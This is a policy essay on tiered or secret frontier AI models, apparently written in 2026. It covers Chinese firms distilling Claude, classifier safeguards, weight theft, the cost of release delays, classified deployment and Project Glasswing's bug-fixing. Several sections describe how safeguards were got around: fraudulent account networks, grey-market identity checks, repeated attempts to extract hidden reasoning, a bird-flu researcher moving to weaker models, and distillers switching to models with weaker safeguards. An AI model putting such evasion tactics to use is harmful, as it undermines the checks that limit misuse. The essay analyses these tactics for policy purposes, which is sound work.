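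But the amount of code is a poor measure of research. A company can write eight times as much code and learn little more if its chips limit how many experiments it can run. Epoch's index shows no acceleration in general ability up to the spring. It rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, and by nine points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a rate of 13 a year. If American companies were increasing their lead, Chinese models should also have been falling further behind, but in hacking they were catching up until at least July. None of these figures would show a speed-up that began in the second half of 2026.

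Secrecy could also weaken the feedback in which each model speeds up work on the next. This feedback works only if the people building the next model can use the current one freely, as staff at AI companies do today with undisclosed models. An agency that restricted a model to intelligence work would get good intelligence but no faster AI research, while competitors abroad kept using their best models to build better ones.

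## What a public version reveals about the secret one

A public AI model helps other developers catch up with the secret one. They can train their own models on the public model's answers. If the public version is the secret model with safeguards added, they can also try to bypass the safeguards. They can learn what is achievable even from an announcement. Keeping the strongest model off the market would stop outsiders from copying it directly, but would do less to slow a rival with its own researchers and computing power.

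### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and adjusts the student's weights until its answers are similar to the teacher's. AI companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

A company that distils its own model can train the student model on the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next word at each step, perhaps 90% to one word and 8% to another. An outsider usually sees only the word that the teacher chose, and would have to repeat the question about a hundred times to estimate that 8% to within about five percentage points.

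The reasoning a teacher writes out before it answers is therefore especially valuable to outsiders, because it can teach the student a method for many problems, while a correct answer helps with one. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. The student then improves by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, and may end up better than the teacher at some tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek using Anthropic's Claude models as graders in this way.

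Distillation can transfer abilities that the questions put to the teacher barely covered. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that distilling a frontier model can help a student acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it gave no figures. Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher's weights or training method, and the teacher's safeguards generally don't carry over.

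Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He argued that if training on another model's outputs were enough, anyone could catch up with leading Chinese models such as GLM and Kimi K3 that way, and nobody has. This is a good argument, particularly because GLM's weights are public, so imitators can see all of its probabilities as well as its answers. But distillation may still help a company that already has a good model of its own.

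### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In June it told American lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Its September report covered seven companies and gave much larger numbers:

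| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure | Accounts in the September report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two groups |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
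| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic said the seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. It said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 in ten days, showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the answers for training. One of those customers, which Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. By releasing a model publicly, an American developer can evidently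 learn a rival's secrets too.

The American government made similar accusations in September. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Their dates don't all fit, because they listed GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025.

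The companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three accused in February had responded publicly. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, and quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The six companies that the agencies named in September did not immediately respond either, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.

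China's Ministry of Commerce has responded on behalf of the accused companies. In July, a spokesperson said that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry may be right that distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge that the companies used fake accounts.

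### Whether Kimi K3 is a copy of Fable

The most disputed accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Braden Hancock, co-founder of Snorkel AI, considered this nearly impossible. He pointed out that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, which left two weeks to collect the data, train the model and release it.

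Hancock overlooked the three days in June before Anthropic switched Fable off. Three days could be enough to collect useful data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that peak rate, three days would yield almost 9 million.

But Moonshot could hardly have built K3 from scratch on that data. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Training a model that size takes far longer than a few weeks. Moonshot might have used Fable's answers to improve a nearly finished model, in which case Kratsios and Hancock could both be partly right.

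Anthropic's report gives the White House little support. It says only one of the distillation cases it covers involved a model of Fable's class, and the only such attempt it describes is Zhipu's. Its account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus, a weaker line of models, but not Fable. The government may have other evidence, but it has not published enough to settle the matter.

### Hidden abilities and absent ones

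A public model can be safer than the secret one because it lacks certain abilities or because safeguards hide them. Anthropic took the second approach with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the same of the current versions. Organisations that do approved work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply to use Mythos.

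Classifiers check each request to Fable. If one detects hacking, most kinds of biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Axios, Opus 4.8 is not capable enough to complete the high-risk requests. Fable still has the dangerous abilities, so if the classifiers miss a dangerous request, the full model answers it, as in the failure that led to the June export controls.

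For everything else, customers get the secret model. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never switched to Opus, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. This is good for customers, but it also lets distillers learn from almost all of the secret model's general abilities. If Anthropic is right that general reasoning helps a student model with biology and hacking, blocking questions on those subjects is only a partial defence.

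The choice also matters if someone steals the weights:

| Public version | What a user gets if the safeguards fail | What a distiller can learn from | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret model behind safeguards | The secret model's hidden abilities | Most of the secret model's general ability | The secret model |
| An older model | The older model's abilities | The older model | The older model |
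| A smaller model distilled from the secret one | Whatever abilities it acquired | A weaker imitation of the secret model | The smaller model |

A company that sells access to the secret model behind safeguards has to keep the model's weights in every data centre that serves it to the public. It cannot move them to an isolated military site without withdrawing the product. If the public version were an older or smaller model, the government could keep the secret model's weights only at such a site.

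An example from Anthropic suggests how much safer a model is when it lacks a dangerous ability. A researcher outside the United States was using Claude for risky work on bird flu. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these two models provided mostly clerical help with data and planning, because they could not do expert-level biology.

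### Account checks, hidden reasoning and usage limits

Developers have tried to make distillation harder, mostly by identifying and banning the accounts used for it. Anthropic can require customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. But Uren describes a grey market that supplies Chinese users with false identities and recruits people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. Access can cost 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because some resellers also sell records of the conversations to AI companies. University staff, programmers and hobbyists also use this market, so it would survive even if every AI company stopped using it.

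Bans have mainly forced distillers to change accounts. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Distillers could also get around usage limits by adding accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged about 850 exchanges a day per account. A limit of 100 a day would have forced it to use about 30,000 accounts, and one proxy network was already running more than 20,000. The limit would also frustrate legitimate customers whose coding agents make hundreds of requests a day.

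Hiding a model's full reasoning makes copying the model less efficient. Claude now provides only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model. One developer tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting the full reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign, so a defence that stops nearly every attempt can still fail if the attacker can repeat the successful ones.

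The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Distillers can detect this by checking the model's answers to questions they have already solved, much as differential GPS checked a signal against a known position. The agencies said Chinese companies already test for such countermeasures. A paying customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without warning.

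Fable's classifiers have the best record so far, but they did not protect the hacking abilities of other American models. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities, but gave up after the safeguards made the attempt less effective. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

These measures did not stop distillation in the first half of 2026, and the reported volume rose. They may have worked better since then, if Ahmed is right that the crackdown helped widen the gap.

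### Knowing that something is possible

If a company announces that a model can do something new, other developers learn that the goal is achievable, even if they have never used the model, and can justify spending more to reach it. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and would earn $2 billion if it worked. A developer that gives it a 20% chance of working expects to earn $400 million, less than the cost. If a competitor's announcement raises that estimate to 50%, the expected earnings are $1 billion and the run is worth trying. The estimate stays below 100% because the developer still has to find a method.

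Announcements can also reveal how a company achieved a capability. Anthropic said in June that Mythos-class models had beaten specialised biology models at predicting how a genetic change affects the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although it had not trained them for this task. This suggested to competitors that better general reasoning could produce such an ability. Anthropic also priced Mythos 5 at less than half as much as the preview version, with similar or better performance. Competitors could guess that models this capable had become cheaper to run, although the lower price may also reflect a smaller profit margin.

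A government could avoid giving such hints by hiding the secret model's existence, as GCHQ hid its invention of public-key encryption. Companies have commercial reasons to disclose their unreleased models. Outsiders knew about OpenAI's gold-medal mathematics model months before its release, for example. Such hints are less useful to competitors already pursuing the same goal, as OpenAI was when Anthropic announced Mythos.

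### Theft and departing staff

Stealing the weights is the only way to get an exact copy of the secret model. Acharya and Delaney point out that a thief who waits for a model's public release stays behind, so undisclosed models are the more valuable target. Releasing only weaker versions to the public would make them even more valuable, because the wider the gap between the secret and public models, the less an outsider can get by paying for the public one.

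Security at AI companies has not matched that value. On a scale by the research institute RAND, level 1 keeps out amateur hackers and level 5 keeps out the most capable states. Google said in 2025 that its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with level 2. In July 2025, an American government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights, but *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites no confirmed case.

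Trusted partners are another weak point. Recorded Future mentions a single-source report that the White House suspected a "China-linked group" of gaining access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil that model or Mythos 5. Both could be true, since someone with access might use a model for hacking without trying to copy it.

Stolen documents are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because a competitor would still need engineers and chips to make use of them, but more people can take them. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology, including how the company runs its data centres.

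Staff can also spread methods without stealing anything. An engineer who changes employer remembers which experiments failed, and California, where many leading AI companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. A developer could impose stricter rules on staff who work on its secret models, but those rules would not cover what recruits had already learned elsewhere, or former colleagues who know the same things.

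### Whether holding back the best model slows imitators

Distillers can copy only what they can reach. All the campaigns that Anthropic reported targeted its generally available models, and MiniMax's quick switch to a new one suggests that distillers want the latest. A government that keeps the strongest model off the market denies them the best teacher. This is probably the most convincing reason for a tiered regime, but how much time it gains depends on how fast a rival could progress without copying:

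*time until a rival matches the secret model = the shorter of: release delay + time to copy; time to build an equal without copying it*

Suppose copying takes four months from a model's public release. The table shows how long after the secret model's completion two different rivals would match it:

| Release delay | A rival that would need 12 months alone | A rival that would need 6 months alone |
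|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

A six-month delay gains six months against the slower rival but only two against the faster one, against which a longer delay gains nothing more.

Nobody knows how much of China's progress in AI comes from copying stronger models and how much from independent research. Mahmood thinks China's steady lag suggests copying, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. But Epoch AI's estimates of the gap ranged from four to 14 months, which is not very consistent. A company with fewer chips that reads the same published research would also tend to stay some distance behind. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

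Chinese companies come close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing power, which suggests that copying helps. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis estimating that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%. The Brookings Institution thinks large-scale distillation may partly explain why Chinese companies are so close despite this gap.

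Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that Chinese companies also have substantial abilities of their own. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model, including Fable 5, for building the visible parts of websites and apps. A mere copy of Fable would be unlikely to beat the original. Moonshot conceded that K3 was weaker overall than the best American models, according to CyberScoop. The American government also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). If the accusation is true, withholding a model would not have deprived Moonshot of the computing power to train its own.

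Holding back the best model would therefore probably slow Chinese developers by a few months at most, and only if every leading American company did it. Otherwise distillers would switch to whichever strong model was still on sale, as Zhipu did. They could also keep using older public models to mark answers and write exercises. OpenAI and Google would hardly be affected, since they do not need Anthropic's models to build their own.

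## Paying for, staffing and using models that cannot be sold

Holding back its best model costs a developer money. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional in June 2026 that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. He added that the companies had planned their data centres for customers all over the world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government.

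Epoch AI has some evidence that developers have only a short time to earn money from a model. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after four months, and in that time the model probably earned too little to cover what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. Nobody had delayed GPT-5, so even without government restrictions, a developer may not recover its costs from one model and may depend on investors to pay for the next.

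### What a delay does to the income from one model

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. They are detailed enough for a rough worked example, which assumes the following:

- The model costs $6 billion to develop. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers, by the estimate in Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If Anthropic develops one leading model every six months, $6 billion each is about right. OpenAI's costs look similar. It paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025, mainly for training, according to 赵, in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元*.
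- The model brings in $2 billion in its first month, after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's revenue from all its models averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, going by the total in Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.
- American competitors finish an equal model at the same time, and Chinese ones six months later.
- Once an equal model is on sale anywhere, the monthly income halves every four months.

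The last assumption is the most doubtful. Dubach's blog post *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of performance typically falls 50-fold a year, or by half about every two months. Customers use a model more as it gets cheaper, so income should fall more slowly than price.

Under these assumptions, a model released on time earns $12.6 billion over its life. If competitors have already been selling an equal for some months, it earns:

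*income = $12.6 billion × 2^(−months that an equal has already been on sale ÷ 4)*

| Release delay | Only this company has to wait | All American companies have to wait | Every company in the world has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.6 billion | $12.6 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 1 month | $10.6 billion | $12.6 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 6 months | $4.4 billion | $12.6 billion | $12.6 billion |
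| 12 months | $1.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $12.6 billion |

With no delay, the model earns about twice what it cost. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assumes the same return when he describes each model as a business of its own. If the government holds back only one company, a delay of a little over four months eliminates the profit.

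If a delay holds back all American companies equally, none of them loses much until the Chinese model goes on sale. A six-month delay costs them almost nothing, but a twelve-month delay costs them about two thirds of their income and makes every model unprofitable. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against a delay that applies to only one company or outlasts the lead over foreign competitors.

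The table leaves out sales of the previous model to customers who can't have the new one, which may reduce the company's loss. It also leaves out two things that would increase the loss: money that arrives a year late is worth less, and some customers who switch to a competitor never come back. The result also depends heavily on how fast income falls. If income fell 50-fold a year, as prices do, the model would earn $7.2 billion with no delay and $5.2 billion with a one-month delay, which would turn a profit into a loss.

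### What the June restrictions cost Anthropic

By the same arithmetic, the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable would have cost about a tenth of its income, or $1.3 billion. Outside forecasters thought the effect on the whole company was smaller. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) put Anthropic's expected annualized revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion both before and after the suspension. The older Opus and Sonnet models had stayed on sale, and Claude Code, the company's fast-growing programming tool, ran on those. But Fable cost twice as much per word as Opus, so Anthropic lost its most lucrative sales.

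Investors worried more about what the government might do next. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the restrictions "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, because a company is worth less if officials can delay its most valuable product. FutureSearch partly agreed, and expected Anthropic's filings to keep listing the risk even after Commerce lifted the order, because the government had shown in June that it could switch off the company's best model.

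Anthropic's third quarter may be a better guide to what a long delay would do. Revenue grew by 47% over the previous quarter, compared with 144% growth the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought growth slowed mainly because Anthropic's models had become less attractive compared with OpenAI's. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by another $600 million. A rule that held back one company's models would deliberately put that company in the same position, and for longer.

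Anthropic's bills would not shrink along with its sales. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. When the known total was $518 billion, about 80% of it was due whether or not Anthropic used the computers, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Its customers, meanwhile, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

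A delay of a few months would still not bankrupt the company, which had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. The computers would not necessarily stand idle either. Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that it was renting more at high prices, and its researchers could use whatever its customers did not.

### Three ways to pay

Congress could compensate the companies for waiting, pay for separate secret models, or leave the companies to fund secret models from sales of their public ones. The figures below extend the worked example and are compared with the roughly $115 billion that American intelligence agencies requested for the 2026 fiscal year. The defence budget is around $1 trillion.

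| What the government would pay for | Cost per year | Compared with the intelligence budget |
|---|---|---|
| Development of two secret models | $12 billion | 10% |
| Compensation to three American companies for a twelve-month delay, at two models a year each | $49 billion | 42% |
| All the operating costs of a company like Anthropic, at the rate of its third quarter | $70 billion | 61% |

Any of these sums would fit into the defence budget, but all are far larger than the contracts the government has been signing. The Pentagon contract in dispute with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, roughly the company's daily revenue in the third quarter. Compensation would also rise every year if sales kept growing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in the year to September.

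Twelve billion dollars a year is probably too low an estimate for separate models, because it covers only the computing for development. A project with no customers would also have to pay its researchers and buy computers to run the finished models. The true cost would probably be between the figures in the first and last rows.

There is no sign of such funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse the order created.

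Funding the secret models from public sales would cost taxpayers least. Anthropic's third-quarter operating profit, before share-based pay and some charitable charges, was about $2.6 billion, or 15% of revenue. At that rate it could pay for a $6 billion secret model every seven months, if its shareholders agreed. But that profit depends on sales of the public models. If a twelve-month delay made each of them lose money, there would be nothing to spend on secret ones, so this method works only if the delay is short.

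A developer can save more by training one model and selling a restricted version of it, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable. Customers then pay for the training of both, but this arrangement also reveals the most about the secret model. If the public version were a separate, older model, someone other than its customers would have to pay for the newer one.

### Foreign researchers and security clearances

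A classified project could normally employ only American citizens, since foreigners cannot get a full security clearance. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. A first degree is an imperfect guide to nationality, and some of these researchers have since become citizens, but a citizens-only rule could still easily exclude a third of the people a project would most like to hire.

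Getting a top secret clearance took most applicants up to about eight months in 2025. At the rate of improvement METR estimates, the length of task the best models can handle nearly quadruples in eight months. A researcher who applied for clearance to work on one secret model would probably start work on its successor instead.

The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using both new models, whatever their jobs and however thoroughly the company had vetted them. They could go back to older models for two weeks without much harm, but a lasting ban would have forced Anthropic to divide its research teams by nationality. The people it moved off the best projects would have had good reason to leave for a competitor or another country. A clearance requirement would probably exclude even more staff, because it would also bar permanent residents, whom export rules usually treat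 like citizens.

Trump's 5 June memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), addresses the staff shortage in other ways. It directs agencies to use special hiring and pay rules for technical experts, set up a reserve of outside specialists they can call on, and help willing companies vet their own employees. The published text does not order faster clearances.

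### Getting a model onto a classified network

An agency benefits from a lead only once its staff can use the model:

*usable lead = exclusive lead − time to approve and install the model*

The time needed to install a model varies widely. Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated network for top secret work in May 2024, about fourteen months after its public release. A year later, the weights of o3 reached Los Alamos within about a month of release. If the exclusive lead is six months, a one-month delay leaves about five months of use, and a fourteen-month delay leaves none. Ordinary purchasing could take even longer, more than two and a half years at the CIA.

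The memorandum treats this as a problem the government already had in 2026. It gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing with the aim of "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce. The White House evidently believed that the public could use better models than defence and intelligence staff could, which is the reverse of a tiered regime. Making the public wait for new models would close that gap without improving the models those staff use.

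The memorandum also directs agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". Agencies should adapt commercial or open-source models, and develop their own only where security or the mission rules those out. The memorandum also calls for a plan for high-security computing centres, if Congress provides the money, and for shared stores of data and models that several classified networks can use.

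Some of the connections already existed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum says that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks. If the agreements work as intended, future models should reach those networks at closer to o3's pace than GPT-4's. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that he favoured moving fast but that doing so without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

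### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The government can also lose access to a model by quarrelling with its maker. Claude was the first commercial language model approved for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Until the spring of 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company approved for classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

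In February Anthropic questioned the reported use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran. The administration declared the company a "supply chain risk", cancelled its federal contracts and began moving to other suppliers. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and in August a federal judge blocked the blacklisting.

The Pentagon said in mid-June that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. The switch was still incomplete after more than three months, even though good substitutes were on the market and the Pentagon strongly wanted to drop the supplier. The NSA kept using Mythos, reportedly under an exception of up to a year that the memorandum allows for pressing needs. If only one company could build a secret model, an agency using it would have no substitute, and the company would have a great deal of bargaining power.

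The memorandum is meant to prevent this from happening again. It requires agencies to buy from several suppliers and make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or secretly alter a model the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum's effect would depend on the clauses officials negotiate.

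If the government holds its own copy of the weights, the company cannot switch the model off, though it can refuse to supply the next one. Buying from several companies also reduces the risk of being cut off, but in a tiered regime each additional supplier is another place from which someone could steal a secret model.

### Keeping only the data and tuning secret

A government could avoid most of these costs by letting everyone buy the same models and keeping secret only what it does with them. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued this in 2024 in response to Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of a Manhattan Project for AI. Tabarrok accepted that AI would become extremely powerful and that armies would need it, but armies also need electricity, and no government made that a secret project. A B-2 bomber depends on electricity and jet engines, but having both isn't enough to build one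 without the blueprints and specialised engineers. He argued that most military technology combines an open industry with a few secret steps at the end, and that nuclear weapons are the exception because the state controls so much of the supply chain.

For AI, the last steps are the data an agency gives the model, the extra training that adapts it to a task, and the software that lets it act. Tabarrok used an example from Aschenbrenner to show how much these steps could matter. GPT-4 on its own solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a programming test, while Devin, a product that added tools and instructions to a model, solved 14 to 23%.

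Under this scheme, an agency's intercepted messages and maps of foreign networks stay secret however good the public models become, and the agency can move them to each new commercial model. Its advantage therefore lasts even when a Chinese company catches up. The developers keep their customers and foreign researchers, and taxpayers pay only for the adaptation. The NSA already protects classified data with layers of commercial equipment for similar reasons.

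Anthropic's Claude Gov comes fairly close to this. In June 2025 the company announced custom models for American agencies that handle classified information, and said some agencies were already using them (The Washington Times, 2025). The models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material. Only people who work in classified settings can use them, so the models themselves are exclusive, which goes further than Tabarrok's argument requires. But Anthropic described them as tuned for this work, not as more capable in general. The memorandum's preference for adapting commercial products makes the same approach general policy.

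The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about how much an agency has to add to a model before it is useful as a weapon. Tabarrok conceded that if AI turned out to be a single system that could do anything on command, governments would try hard to deny everyone else access. A rival could also add its own data and software, and might do it well.

Results since 2024 have weakened his case in programming and hacking. Fable 5 scored 95% on a revised version of SWE-bench. It too had software around it, but most of such a large improvement must come from the model. Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network without secret government data. A foreign military that obtained such a model would have most of what it needed for programming and hacking.

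In intelligence analysis and military planning, however, even an excellent model can do little without the agency's own files, so Tabarrok's scheme looks better there than a secret tier. For the few abilities that are dangerous with almost nothing added to the model, a narrow restriction like the one the NSA is considering for code-breaking would cost far less than withholding whole models.

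## What a temporary lead gives defenders and what the delay costs

When a dangerous ability will spread whatever the government does, holding it back is useful only if defenders use the time to prepare. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, based a policy on this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She called the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability an "adaptation buffer."

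Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards. She thought this would fail because any given ability quickly gets cheaper. A government can find out who is nearest to superintelligence by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters, but to stop amateurs from engineering smallpox it would have to watch more people every year, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer.

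She compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. Real nuclear controls have taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and military force. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that these controls were somewhat enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

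Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread, as well as to slow its spread. Toner's buffer adds a deadline. For software flaws, defenders meet it if:

*time to find a flaw + check it + write a patch + install the patch < exclusive lead*

If repairs take longer than the lead lasts, attackers get the ability while some flaws are still open, so the delay reduces the damage but doesn't prevent all of it.

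Toner suggested that developers could lengthen the buffer by holding models back for a while, and researchers could do so by getting better at predicting which abilities are coming. A good forecast can give defenders more time than the exclusive lead, because they can start before the model exists. The extra time matters most in biology. A universal flu vaccine, one of the measures on her list, would take far longer than the four to eight months by which American models usually lead, though stockpiling masks might not. She also warned that AI could advance too fast for any of this to work.

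### What Mythos found for its first users

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 partners in April 2026 so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. In one of these, an encryption library on billions of devices, Mythos found a flaw that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

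In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. But *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive only the results, which allowed Anthropic to reach more defenders without giving them the model.

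### How long the repairs took

Mozilla fixed flaws in its Firefox browser very quickly. In a single release, it fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. In April, it fixed 423 security bugs of all kinds, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits more than 100 people with contributing code. Mozilla had already built a system for finding, sorting and tracking bugs using an older Claude model, so it only had to swap in Mythos. It also owns the code, so it didn't need to persuade anyone else to fix the bugs.

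Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for this part of the project:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
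| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Seven months after the project began, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average understates how long repairs take because it leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then.

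The backlog is also growing. Between early September and early November, the models added nearly 12,000 candidates, while the number of patches rose from 421 to 629. At that pace, maintainers would need about three years to patch everything already reported to them. Even if half of the reports need no patch, the work would take well over a year. Many of the reports were recent, so the pace may improve.

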